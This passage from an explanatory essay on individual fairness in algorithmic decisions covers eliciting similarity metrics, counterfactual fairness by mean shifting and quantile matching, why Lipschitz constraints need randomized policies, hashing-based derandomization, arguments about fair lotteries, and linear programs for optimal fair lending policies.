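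Other researchers ask people for simpler judgements. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts can hardly judge how similar two people are but can say who is equally deserving. It therefore collects a graph that links two people if someone thinks they deserve the same treatment. These judgements are subjective and noisy, and cover only a sample of the people in the training data. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) instead uses people's judgements about individual predictions by COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Such judgements may already exist, whereas comparisons usually require a new survey. Some algorithms learn from an auditor who flags unfair decisions while the policy is in use.

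All of these methods learn what the judges think, which may not be what is fair. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment on whether race belongs in the similarity function for recidivism scores. Participants see pairs of defendants whom the function rates as very similar but who received very different scores. If participants think the difference is fair, this counts against the function. If a function that includes race does significantly worse than one that leaves it out, the researchers conclude that race should be ignored. The design is sensible, but participants who think it is fair to give Black defendants higher scores would produce evidence that race is relevant.

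People may also disagree about what a feature means. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) describes a study of whether people compare totals or trends, using income and arrests over four years. A defendant with 3, 1, 0 and 0 arrests in successive years has the same total as one with 0, 0, 1 and 3, but the first defendant's arrests are falling while the second's are rising. Many people would probably want a court to treat the two differently.

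Shah (2026) proves in *Elicited Adaptation* that when communities disagree about which pairs of people deserve protection, satisfying all their standards at once can require changes to the decision probabilities up to n − 1 times as large as the most demanding single standard does, where n is the number of people. Suppose a lender approves five applicants with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One panel considers the first and second applicants alike, and the third and fourth. Another pairs the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth. Both panels allow the probabilities within a pair to differ by at most 0.05. To satisfy either panel alone, the lender has to move some probabilities by at least 0.1. To satisfy both, it has to move some by at least 0.4, because the pairs together link the first applicant to the fifth in four steps, so those two applicants' probabilities can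 differ by at most 0.2.

The choice of which pairs to compare matters as much as the distances. If each of two communities sets rules only for pairs of its own members, a lender could approve everyone in one community and refuse everyone in the other without breaking any rule.

### Does the metric just hide the moral question?

A critic could say that the fairness condition adds nothing morally, because all the difficult judgements are made in choosing the metric d. If d counts neighbourhood as a relevant difference, northern and southern applicants are far apart, and the redlining lender satisfies the condition. Nothing in the condition rules out such a metric. Hu and Rangwala avoid similarity metrics because they think defining one raises ethical problems of its own. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their framework.

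They reply that institutions already rely on judgements of similarity, usually without saying so, and that a public metric can at least be debated. If a regulator publishes a metric that includes neighbourhood, a civil rights organisation can point to it and demand a reason, which nobody can do with a preference hidden in a trained network.

This seems right, but only if outsiders can understand what they read. A Mahalanobis distance over 200 features has 20,100 separate weights, and hardly anyone could say which of them is unjust. A list of example pairs of applicants, with the largest difference in treatment the rule allows for each pair, is much easier to dispute. Anyone can compare two files and object that the applicants deserve the same chance. A regulator that adopts a learned metric should therefore publish such a list along with the weights.

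### The same person in another group

The third approach replaces the judgement of similarity with the causal question of what a person's file would look like if they had belonged to another group. In the opioid example, a Hispanic patient's counterpart is a non-Hispanic patient with the same underlying pain, who would probably have reported more pain.

To answer the question, researchers use a structural causal model, which consists of observed variables, unobserved background causes, and functions that compute each observed variable from its causes. A diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and no loops, shows which variables enter each function. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which barriers in early education lower girls' scores on a university entrance exam. The score is a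 function of sex and a background cause U, which stands for everything else that influences the score.

To compute a counterfactual, the analyst infers the applicant's U from her sex and score, changes the sex in the model, and recomputes the score with the same U. Unlike the edited file, the counterfactual file can differ from the original in score as well as sex.

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness for single predictions in 2017, and Wang and colleagues extended it to policies that make a sequence of decisions. Their condition is that

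P(A_t^{Z←z′}(Ū_t(h_t)) = a) = P(A_t^{Z←z}(Ū_t(h_t)) = a)

for every action a and every possible value z′ of the sensitive attribute Z. The person's actual value is z, and h_t is the person's history up to time t, including earlier actions and rewards. Ū_t(h_t) stands for the background causes that the analyst infers from this history. A_t^{Z←z′} is the action that the policy would draw if the attribute had been z′ while the background causes and all past actions stayed the same.

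In the notation of the general fairness condition, a person and his counterfactual are at distance 0, so the value of L is irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues' definition holds past actions fixed and covers only decisions from now on, because past actions can't be undone. They point out that if past actions could change too, whether a new policy was fair would depend on the old policy that collected the data. But the definition doesn't correct for earlier discrimination. A policy that discriminated against a patient last month might have treated the counterfactual patient better, and he might now be healthier. Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the action probabilities have to be the same for any sequence of past actions that the person might have experienced. This would correct for earlier unfair treatment, but the policy would have less information and therefore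 earn less reward.

### Replacing the data before training

Wang and colleagues achieve counterfactual fairness by changing the training data. Their algorithm first estimates the average next state and reward for every combination of current state, action and group. It then works through each person's history from the beginning.

Suppose a patient in group A reports a pain level of 6 in the first week. The average first report is 5 in group A and 4 in group B. The algorithm subtracts group A's average and adds group B's, which gives a counterfactual report of 6 − 5 + 4 = 5. The patient then gets a short automated call. The model predicts a second-week report of 5.5 for group A patients who reported 6 and got this call, and 4.2 for group B patients who reported 5 and got the same call. The patient actually reports 6, which is 0.5 above the prediction for group A, so the second counterfactual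 report is 4.2 + 0.5 = 4.7.

The weeks must be calculated in order, because the group B prediction for the second week depends on the counterfactual report for the first. Earlier methods for single decisions don't carry this information forward. A deployed policy also has to store the previous week's counterfactual report to compute the next one.

The algorithm then replaces the patient's state with the list of reports for all groups, always in the same order. The list is (6, 5) in the first week and (6, 4.7) in the second. A group B patient with the same background causes would have reported 5 and then 4.7, and the algorithm would produce the same lists. These lists are the policy's only input, so it has to give both patients the same action distribution.

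The algorithm also replaces each reward with the average of the actual and counterfactual rewards, weighted by the size of each group. A policy that learns from the new states and the original rewards is still counterfactually fair, but it may earn less reward than the best fair policy. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the environment works the same way at every step, the best policy of this kind needs only the current list, not the whole history. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore learn it from the new data. *PyCFRL* (2025), a software library for this approach, can reduce overfitting by splitting the data into five parts and processing each with a model fitted to the other four.

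In simulations, where the researchers knew the true counterfactuals, they measured how often a policy's action changed when they switched the attribute. A policy that ignored the attribute became less fair as they strengthened the attribute's effect on the features. The new method remained much fairer, and it improved with more training data.

### Matching quantiles

Adding and subtracting averages works only if belonging to a group shifts everyone's features by the same amount in a given situation. Zhang and colleagues drop this requirement by matching a person's rank instead.

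On a hypothetical exam, group A has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and group B has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. For a group A student who scores 70, Wang and colleagues' method gives a counterfactual score of 70 − 60 + 50 = 60. But 60 is two standard deviations above group B's mean, whereas 70 is only one standard deviation above group A's. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, 70 is at about the 84th percentile of group A. The 84th percentile of group B is 50 + 5 = 55, so Zhang and colleagues would treat 55 as the counterfactual.

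Under quantile matching, students at the same percentile of their own groups must be treated alike. A group A student with a score of 70 and a group B student with a score of 55 both have the list (70, 55), so they have the same chance of admission. A group B student with 60 is at the 98th percentile, which corresponds to a score of 80 in group A.

The proof is short. Write the score as f(z, U), where z is the group, and let u be this student's value of U. Suppose that a higher U always means a higher score, in both groups. Then

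P(f(A, U) ≤ f(A, u)) = P(U ≤ u) = P(f(B, U) ≤ f(B, u))

The left side is the student's percentile in group A, and the right side is the counterfactual score's percentile in group B. The two are equal because both equal the percentile of U.

For later decisions, the algorithm finds the percentile of the patient's second report among group A patients with the same first report and the same call. It then finds the second report at that percentile among group B patients who got the same call and whose first report equals the patient's counterfactual first report. It handles rewards the same way.

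The algorithm needs an estimate of the whole distribution in each situation, not just the average, so it takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues usually estimate 99 percentiles. When they used only 9 in one simulation, the share of decisions that changed with the attribute rose from about 4% to 8%. The extra computation is worthwhile when groups differ in more than their averages. In simulations where they did, Wang and colleagues' method was less fair and much less stable.

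### What has to be true

Quantile matching assumes that each feature has a single background cause and that more of this cause means a higher value in every group. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible for reported pain, where the cause is the pain a patient actually feels. Several causes are acceptable if they combine into one number, as illness, room temperature and stress might combine into a student's overall comfort during an exam. The assumption is less plausible when a background cause has opposite effects in different groups.

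Suppose a certain kind of upbringing raises exam scores in group A but lowers them in group B. The student with 70 is one standard deviation above the mean in group A because of this upbringing, so in group B he would have been one standard deviation below the mean, at 45. The observed scores in both groups would be the same as before, so we could not tell from any amount of score data whether the right counterpart has 55 or 45.

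| How group membership affects the score | Group B counterpart of a group A student with 70 |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 70 |
| Shifts every score by the same amount | 60 |
| Shifts the scores and narrows their spread | 55 |
| Shifts and narrows them, and reverses the effect of the background cause | 45 |

The groups have different means and spreads, which is evidence against the first two rows. To choose between the last two, an analyst needs to know what the background cause is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the analyst might use existing statistical tests to check whether the cause works in the same direction everywhere, but only if the analyst can also estimate the cause.

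Features with few possible values cause another problem. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B own their homes. Ranked by homeownership, the top 60% of group A are all homeowners, but only half of the top 60% of group B are. A group A homeowner's file therefore doesn't contain enough information to tell whether he would have owned a home as a member of group B.

The causal diagram must also be correct. Both methods assume that nothing influences both the sensitive attribute and the features. For example, a lender's branch in a group B neighbourhood may be next to a university, so that its group B applicants are mostly students with short credit histories. Their credit scores are lower because of their age, not their ethnicity. Quantile matching would still treat the whole difference as an effect of ethnicity, and would pair a 20-year-old student in group B with an established borrower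 in group A.

Unrecorded influences on past decisions are also a problem. If loan officers approved people who made a good impression in an interview, and this impression also predicted repayment, the model would attribute to the loan what was due to the borrower's character. The opioid study avoids this because a program chose the calls using only recorded information.

Critics doubt that anyone can meet these requirements. Frauen and colleagues argue that the exact causal structure is rarely known in practice, which also rules out methods that block only the causal routes someone considers unfair. Hu and Rangwala call the assumptions untestable. A more cautious version of counterfactual fairness uses only features that the sensitive attribute doesn't affect, but they note that many problems have few such features.

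Zhang and colleagues tested their method in simulations that broke its assumptions. When they added more background causes or made the effects non-monotone, the share of decisions that changed stayed near or below 10% in some settings and rose mildly in others. The method was still among the fairest, apart from choosing at random. This is encouraging, but the simulations covered only a few kinds of error. Real data has no true counterfactuals to check against, so for the opioid study they had to measure fairness using their own method's estimates. An error in the assumptions could therefore make an unfair policy look fair.

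### Can anyone switch race or sex?

Even a perfect causal diagram might not settle the matter, because some critics deny that race or sex can be a cause in such a model. On one view, a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle change while leaving everything else alone, the way a medical trial assigns a drug, and nobody can assign a person's race.

A common response is to change what the decision-maker perceives. Researchers can send employers CVs that are identical except for the name and count the replies. The experiment is well defined, but like editing the attribute on a file, it holds everything else fixed, so it can't detect discrimination through other features that differ between the groups.

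Another objection is that race is partly a matter of where a person's family could live, which schools were open to them and how other people treat them. If the model keeps all this fixed, very little remains to switch, but if it changes all of it, it is hard to say in what sense the result is still the same person. The definitions can be unclear about what stays fixed. Wang and colleagues describe switching an applicant's gender while everything else stays the same. Zhang and colleagues stress that the exam score may also change, because the applicant might have faced different barriers. The formula supports the second reading, since it fixes only the background causes and past actions.

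Defenders can choose a starting point, such as birth, and consider how the person's life would have gone from there. This works better for sex than for ethnicity, because the same parents could easily have had a son instead of a daughter, but a child of a different ethnicity would usually have had different parents. Parents influence a child's ethnicity as well as their income, schooling and neighbourhood, and the causal diagram rules out this kind of common influence.

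A designer can use quantile matching without winning this argument, however, because the calculation only pairs people who have the same rank in their own groups. The case for affirmative action supports this pairing without claiming anything about switching race. If unequal schooling has held group B back, its best students are plausibly similar to group A's best students. Used as a similarity metric, the method then puts the student who scored 70 and the student who scored 55 at distance 0. Anyone who adopts it has to defend that choice publicly, including to the group A student who scored 65, who is at the 69th percentile of his group and now has a weaker claim to admission than someone who scored ten points lower.

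## Why does the constraint need randomness, and is it fair to let chance decide?

A yes-or-no rule without randomness gives every applicant an approval probability of either 0 or 1. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores. With L = 5, the approval probabilities of applicants at 0.699 and 0.701 may differ by at most 5 × 0.002 = 0.01, but they differ by 1. A larger L would not solve the problem, because two applicants on opposite sides of the threshold can always be closer together.

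The same thing happens with more complicated rules. If we change a refused applicant's file into an approved applicant's file in tiny steps, the decision has to flip at some step, and the files just before and after the flip are nearly identical. A stochastic policy can instead raise the approval probability slightly at each step. Xue and colleagues show that the best policy under the constraint does this near the decision boundary.

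### When a fixed rule can pass

A fixed rule satisfies the constraint if it gives everyone the same decision, or if everyone it approves is at least 1/L away from everyone it refuses. With L = 5, the lender's threshold of 0.7 would satisfy the constraint if no applicant scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but the next applicant might score in that range.

A fixed rule can also satisfy a constraint that compares each person only with an edited copy of their own file or with their counterfactual. For example, a university that admits everyone above the 80th percentile of their own group is counterfactually fair under quantile matching, even though students at the 79th and 81st percentiles get opposite decisions.

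Randomness may also be unnecessary when the actions form a scale. A lender that accepts everyone, and charges an interest rate that falls gradually as the score rises, can satisfy a Wasserstein limit without randomizing. Xue and colleagues mention research on fair pricing that limits differences in price directly. A lender that can only approve or refuse has no intermediate actions, so it can treat applicants gradually better as their scores rise only by raising their probability of approval.

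### When people can pay to improve their scores

Zuo and Khalili, in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, consider people who respond to the rule, such as students who take up an activity because it might get them into college. Raising a score by δ costs g(δ), and approval is worth 1/λ in the same units, so people raise their scores to get approved if the cost is at most 1/λ. If the approval threshold is t and the largest improvement worth making is r, everyone whose score is between t − r and t moves up to t.

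Suppose the cost is 100δ² and approval is worth 1, so r is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, applicants at 0.69, 0.65 and 0.60 all get loans, at costs of 0.01, 0.25 and 1 respectively. An applicant at 0.599 incurs no cost and gets no loan. Both the approval probability and the cost therefore jump from 0 to 1 between 0.599 and 0.60. Zuo and Khalili prove that every fixed threshold high enough to exclude somebody violates individual fairness in both approval probability and cost, however loose the limit.

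Their proof assumes that people with nearly equal scores always have nearly equal features. This can't be true if there are two or more continuous features, because very different people will have the same score. The conclusion still holds because the step-by-step argument above works for any score that changes continuously.

A better objection is that the two jumps cancel out. The applicant at 0.60 pays 1 for a loan worth 1 and gains nothing, just like the applicant at 0.599. If fairness were about benefit minus cost, this fixed threshold would satisfy the constraint with L = 20. But this assumes that everyone values a loan equally and finds it equally easy to pay. That is unlikely, so it makes sense to look at decisions and costs separately.

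The solution that Zuo and Khalili propose is to draw the threshold from a probability density p(t). A person with score s gets approved if the threshold is at most s + r, so the approval probability is the total density up to that point:

P(approve | s) = ∫_{t ≤ s + r} p(t) dt

If the threshold's density is never more than m, two people's approval probabilities differ by at most m times the difference in their scores. For example, a threshold drawn evenly from 0.6 to 0.8 has density 5, so applicants whose scores are 0.01 apart have approval probabilities that differ by at most 0.05. If the score can change by up to c per unit of distance between people, the lender needs m to be at most L/c.

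A cap on the density also limits differences in expected cost. As a person's score rises, they can reach higher thresholds, which adds to the expected cost, but the thresholds they could already reach cost less to meet. Neither effect can exceed m/λ per unit of score, and they work in opposite directions, so a cap of λL/c is enough. Zuo and Khalili's cap is somewhat stricter than necessary.

To find the most accurate density, they estimate the error rate at each threshold after people have responded to it. They then divide the range of thresholds into K bins of width w, keep the density constant within each, and solve

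minimize Σ_k A_k p_k, subject to Σ_k w p_k = 1 and 0 ≤ p_k ≤ m

Here p_k is the density in bin k, and A_k is the error rate added up over the bin. This is a linear program, because the unknown densities appear only in weighted sums. Sorting the bins is enough to solve it, although Zuo and Khalili warn that a solution could take exponential time when there are many bins. The lender gives the bin with the fewest errors the maximum density, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

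They can also equalize approval rates across groups by giving each group its own density and adding another linear condition, though sorting is no longer enough. The cap then applies only within each group, so two people with the same score in different groups may have very different chances of approval.

The model assumes that people see the drawn threshold before they pay. If they had to pay first, the guarantee could fail. With a threshold drawn evenly from 0.6 to 0.8, an applicant at 0.5875 would find it just worthwhile to pay 0.0625 to move up by 0.025, which would give them a 6.25% chance of approval. Anyone slightly lower would do nothing and have no chance, so the chance of approval would again jump, though by much less.

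However, keeping the draw secret can discourage gaming. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, describe a contest in which every fixed threshold is only 50% accurate. Suppose half the contestants are qualified and score 2, the rest score 1, raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.6, and winning is worth 1. With a threshold of 2, every unqualified contestant moves up and wins. If the threshold is equally likely to be 1 or 2, moving up improves their chance of winning by only 0.5, which isn't worth 0.6. They stay at 1 and lose half the time, so accuracy rises to 75%.

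### Separate draws and shared draws

A random policy can be fair before the draw (ex ante) and still give similar people opposite decisions after it (ex post). Xue and colleagues say that their constraint is only ex ante. How often similar people get different decisions depends on how the lender makes the draws.

Suppose two applicants have approval probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50. If the lender draws separately for each, they get different decisions with probability 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50, or 50%. If it uses one random threshold for both, they get different decisions 5% of the time, when the threshold falls between 0.50 and 0.55.

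No method can make the two applicants' decisions differ less than 5% of the time, which is the total variation distance, because the chance that both get a particular decision can't exceed the smaller of their two probabilities for it. The smaller probabilities are 0.50 for approval and 0.45 for refusal, so the applicants can get the same decision at most 95% of the time. The same reasoning works for any number of actions, because the smaller probabilities always add up to 1 minus the total variation distance.

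A lender could also coordinate the draws so that these two applicants get different decisions as often as possible, which is 95% of the time. The fairness constraint permits this because it applies only to each person's own probabilities. Anyone who cares about ex post fairness therefore has to regulate the draw separately.

A shared threshold also ensures that the lender never refuses one applicant while approving another with a lower approval probability. The disadvantage is that a single random draw decides everyone's outcome. If 1,000 applicants each have an approval probability of 0.5, the lender approves either all of them or none. With separate draws, it would usually approve between about 470 and 530.

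In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) suggest filling a fixed number of places by systematic sampling, a method from 1949. The organizer lays the candidates' probabilities end to end along a line, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and selects whoever is at that point and at every whole unit after it. Each candidate wins with exactly their assigned probability, and the number of winners never varies. But if candidates with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50 are next to each other on the line, they get different results 95% of the time. Shuffling the order first brings that figure closer to 50%. Some differences are unavoidable, because two people competing for one place can't both get it.

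### Trying again until the draw succeeds

If the classifier makes a fresh random draw for every application, people can raise their chance of acceptance by reapplying. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a random spam filter that stops 99% of messages. A spammer who sends 300 copies has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

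Repeated applications can also turn a small gap into a large one. Two applicants' approval probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 differ by only 0.05, but after ten applications each, their chances of at least one approval are 40% and 65%. People who can keep applying also gain an advantage over those who can't.

The obvious remedy is to fix each person's draw in advance. Cotter and colleagues do this with a hash function, which turns a file into a number that looks random but is always the same for that file, and they use the number as the file's threshold. A spammer can still get a new draw by adding a space to the message, and a loan applicant could get one by reporting one more dollar of income. A lender would do better to compute the number from something the applicant can't change, such as a national identity number combined with a secret key.

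### Turning a random rule into a fixed one

Hashing is an example of derandomization, which replaces a stochastic classifier with a fixed one that behaves similarly overall. A simpler method is to always take the most likely action. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) does this when users need a fixed classifier, although it may lower accuracy or slightly violate the paper's fairness limits. For individual fairness, this method is a poor choice because it brings back the jump at 0.5. It can also change the overall approval rate drastically. For example, if everyone's approval probability is 0.51, the approval rate rises from about 51% to 100%.

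Hashing preserves the overall rates much better, but Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that it can be almost as unfair as possible to similar people. Their definition of fairness is ex post, meaning that it limits how often two people get different decisions. When approval probabilities are close to 0.5, two nearly identical files with separately hashed thresholds get different decisions about half of the time. A single random threshold for everyone preserves fairness perfectly, but makes the number of approvals unpredictable.

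Their compromise uses locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts similar people in the same bucket. The chance that two people land in different buckets equals the distance between them. Each bucket gets its own random threshold. Suppose the applicants with 0.55 and 0.50 are 0.05 apart. They share a bucket 95% of the time, and when they do, they get different decisions 5% of the time. Otherwise they get different decisions half of the time. Overall, they get different decisions about 7% of the time (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5).

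| Thresholds | Chance of different decisions | Number of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each file | 50% | Predictable |
| One for each bucket of similar people | 7% | Fairly predictable if there are many buckets |
| One for everyone | 5% | Can vary widely |

The bucket method looks like the best option for a lender with many applications, but it works only for similarity metrics that have suitable hash functions. Wu and colleagues also show that choosing evenly among a small number of fixed rules isn't enough. If at least one of N rules approves some people and refuses others, some arbitrarily close pair will get different decisions with probability at least 1/N, which is 20% for five rules.

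All these guarantees apply before the lender draws its thresholds. After that the rule is fixed, and some similar people will be on opposite sides of it. For an original policy with L = 1, Wu and colleagues calculate that their method has a 75% chance of giving the same decision to at least 76% of the pairs within 0.05 of each other. If the lender then keeps the thresholds for ten years, the same applicants stay unlucky throughout. Redrawing them once a year, say, would give people another chance without rewarding those who apply every day.

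### Is a lottery fair?

A refused applicant could object that a draw is arbitrary because its result doesn't depend on their ability to repay. The philosopher John Broome has done the most to develop a reply. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argues that utilitarianism can't adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies Broome's later theory to algorithms. In this theory, a person has a claim to a good if fairness gives a reason for them to receive it. Two patients who are equally ill and have waited equally long have equal claims to a single kidney. Giving it to one of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery at least gives each of them a chance. Broome extends this to nearly equal claims. If equal claims call for equal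 chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance.

This is very close to the argument for the Lipschitz constraint, but Broome also wants chances to be proportional to the strength of people's claims, so that everyone with a claim gets some chance. The constraint allows a lender to refuse weak applicants with certainty, or even to refuse everyone. Broome accepts that last implication. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes him as holding that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness even if none of them gets anything. So fairness can't be the only thing that matters, and Broome (1998) agrees in *Kamm on fairness*. He thinks that if you can save either five people or one, tossing a coin would be fair, but you should save the five anyway.

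Proportional lotteries work badly when claims are very unequal. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has 1%, a weighted lottery will occasionally choose the second. The philosopher Brad Hooker considers a similar result a great unfairness. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some places to the strongest candidates and holding a lottery only among those near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to offer help to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lottery lowered the share of correctly chosen people by only 0.8%.

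This partial lottery violates the Lipschitz constraint, though. If half of the places go to the top candidates and the rest are allocated by lottery among twice as many people as there are places left, the chance of success drops sharply from 1 to about 0.5, and then to 0. Science funders' lotteries often have the same problem. Goldberg and colleagues tested two existing designs on papers from two machine-learning conferences and found that changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They recommend making the chance rise in a straight line with the score, from 0 for weak candidates to 1 for strong ones.

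Even this design can select a candidate over a slightly better one. If the organizer knew every difference in quality exactly and never let a weaker candidate win in place of a stronger one, they would always select the top k. Under that fixed rule, the chance of selection drops from 1 to 0 between the last winner and the first loser, however similar they are. So when places are limited, the organizer has to choose between respecting every small difference in merit and treating similar people similarly.

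Some philosophers accept lotteries only as tie-breakers between equal claims, and deny that a chance of winning can make up for giving the good to someone with a weaker claim. Others doubt that anyone could calculate the right weights for a lottery. But Jain and colleagues point out that claims are usually uncertain. Suppose two applicants have estimated repayment probabilities of 0.71 and 0.69, each with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and there is no other evidence, there is a 39% chance that the second applicant's true probability is higher. A fixed rule that picks the higher estimate would choose the first applicant every time, as if this weak evidence were conclusive.

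This seems to be the best argument for randomness, but it justifies only about as much randomness as there is error in the estimates. A very small L would also require a lottery between people whom the lender can easily tell apart, which would need a different justification.

One argument for letting chance decide is that many decision-makers may use the same model. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-software vendor. If three employers apply the same fixed cut-off, all three reject a candidate just below it. If each instead gives that candidate an independent 0.5 chance of acceptance, all three reject the candidate only 12.5% of the time. If the employers shared a random threshold, however, they would again all reject the same people.

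Broome's theory is about goods that can't go to everyone who has a claim. If a bank has enough money to lend to two borderline applicants, their claims don't really compete. A lottery may still be a reasonable way to avoid a sharp cut-off, but the case for it is weaker. Jain and colleagues think randomizing outcomes in criminal justice would be unfair, because a court should judge each defendant's case separately rather than compare defendants. Their argument would rule out a random policy for bail, even one that satisfies the constraint. Where the law allows it, a court could instead make conditions gradually stricter as risk rises, for example by requiring more frequent reporting.

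## What is the best policy the constraint allows, and what does it cost?

The best fair policy has the highest expected reward of all policies that satisfy the constraint. The lender gives up the difference between that reward and the expected reward of the best policy without the constraint.

### Choosing probabilities for a list of people

Suppose a lender has a list of applicants and knows the expected reward of approving and of refusing each one. Let Δ_i be the first minus the second for applicant i, so that Δ_i is positive if approval is better, and let p_i be the approval probability. Compared with refusing everyone, the lender gains p_i Δ_i on average from applicant i. Its problem is therefore to

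maximize Σ_i Δ_i p_i, subject to 0 ≤ p_i ≤ 1 and |p_i − p_j| ≤ L · d(i, j) for every pair

This is a linear program, like the one for choosing a random threshold, because the limit on the absolute value is equivalent to two linear limits, one on p_i − p_j and one on p_j − p_i. Standard software can therefore find the best probabilities. The rewards and distances can come from a neural network or a panel of judges, since they are fixed numbers by the time the lender solves the program.

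Dwork and colleagues introduced this program, in the equivalent form of minimizing an expected loss. With more than two actions, the program has one unknown for each person and action. A log-ratio limit is still linear, because it requires one person's probability of each action to be at most a fixed multiple of the other person's probability of the same action. A total variation limit is also linear if the program has an extra unknown for each absolute difference. Either way, the program's size is polynomial in the number of people and actions.

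They also suggest dividing the work between a company, which states how much it would lose from each possible decision, and a trusted owner of the data, who solves the program. The owner doesn't need to trust the company or know its motives, because the limits hold whatever losses the company states.

The main practical difficulty is the number of pairs. A list of 1,000 applicants has 499,500 pairs, and a list of 100,000 has about 5 billion. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021), which adjusts a model's outputs after training, reports that enforcing the limit on every pair scales poorly for this reason, and that it changed the outputs so much that the model performed badly.

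Often most of the limits are redundant. If the distance between applicants is the difference in a single score, the lender can sort them by score and limit only how differently neighbours are treated. For 1,000 applicants that takes 999 limits instead of 499,500, because the limits between neighbours add up to the limit for any pair further apart. The same reduction works on a grid with several features if the distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. Xue and colleagues solved a program of this kind with 1,647,750 unknowns.

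### Two applicants

Suppose the rule allows a gap of 0.1 between applicants A and B. Approving A gains 0.30 and approving B loses 0.10. Without the rule, the lender would approve A, refuse B and gain 0.30. With the rule, it should keep A's probability exactly 0.1 above B's, since it wants the gap to be as large as possible. If B's probability is p, the expected gain is

0.30 × (p + 0.1) − 0.10 × p = 0.03 + 0.20p

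This increases with p, so the lender should approve B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 1. The expected gain is 0.21.

Now suppose that approving A gains only 0.10 and approving B loses 0.30. The expected gain becomes 0.01 − 0.20p, so p should be 0. The lender refuses B, approves A with probability 0.1, and gains 0.01 instead of 0.10.

The same rule therefore raises B's chance from 0 to 0.9 when A's gain exceeds B's loss, and cuts A's chance from 1 to 0.1 when B's loss is larger. It limits only the difference between the two applicants' chances, so the lender narrows the gap in whichever way reduces its expected reward less. If the gain and the loss are equal, say 0.20 each, every p from 0 to 0.9 is equally good, and the lender can be lenient or severe.

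A regulator could prevent this levelling down by also requiring that nobody's chance of approval falls below what it was before. The program would still be linear. But when approving A gains the lender 0.10 and approving B loses it 0.30, the lender would have to approve A with certainty and B with probability 0.9. It would lose 0.17 on average, so it might prefer to stop lending to people like A and B altogether.

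The number of people also matters. Suppose approving A gains 0.30 and approving B loses 0.10, as in the first example, but there are four applicants identical to B. Approving all four loses 0.40, which is more than the 0.30 gained by approving A. The lender now refuses all four and approves A with probability 0.1, down from 1, although A's file has not changed.

### Who needs a random decision

For a large population, describing the policy as a function of people's features is more useful. Xue and colleagues study the case of two actions, approving or refusing a person with features x, where the reward gap Δ(x) is linear in x. This gap is the expected reward of approving the person minus that of refusing them, and the decision boundary is the set of points where it is 0.

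The best fair policy provably randomizes only within a distance of 1/L from the boundary. Everyone farther away gets, with certainty, the same decision as under the best unconstrained policy. With L = 5, for example, only applicants within 0.2 of the boundary face a random decision.

To see why, suppose L = 5 and a strong applicant who is 0.3 from the boundary has an approval probability of only 0.8. If the lender raised it to 1, it might also have to raise the probabilities of similar people to stay within the limit. Someone 0.1 away would need at least 0.5, but someone 0.2 away could still have 0. So only people less than 0.2 from the applicant might need an increase, and they are all on the profitable side of the boundary too. All these increases add reward, so the original policy wasn't the best one. The same argument in reverse shows that weak applicants far from the boundary should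 have no chance of approval.

The paper's proof does this for a small group of similar people, because one person in a continuous population has no effect on the average. Xue and colleagues extend the result to populations in which some features take only a few values.

The argument holds only if anyone on the other side of the boundary is at least as far away as the boundary. This is true of ordinary distances between features, but it can fail for a metric that puts people with very different files at distance 0. Two such people could be on opposite sides, both far from the boundary by other measures, and the constraint would still require them to have the same probability.

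### Working outwards from the boundary

Approving or refusing a person exactly on the boundary makes no difference to the expected reward. But these people's probabilities restrict everyone else's, and Xue and colleagues show that the lender needs to choose nothing else. Let q(h) be the approval probability at a boundary point h. On the profitable side of the boundary, the best probability is

p(x) = min{1, min_h [q(h) + L · d(x, h)]}

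and on the unprofitable side it is

p(x) = max{0, max_h [q(h) − L · d(x, h)]}

The probability moves towards 1 or 0 as steeply as the constraint permits. Suppose L = 2 and there are only two boundary points, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. An applicant on the profitable side is 0.1 from the first and 0.2 from the second. The first point allows a probability of at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the second at most 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the lender chooses 0.7. An applicant at the same distances on the unprofitable side must get at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 because of the first point and at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 because of the second, so the lender chooses 0.3.

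No fair policy with the same boundary probabilities can earn more than the formula's policy. On the profitable side, a higher probability always earns more, and the formula gives the highest probability a fair policy can use. On the unprofitable side, a lower probability always earns more, and the formula gives the lowest.

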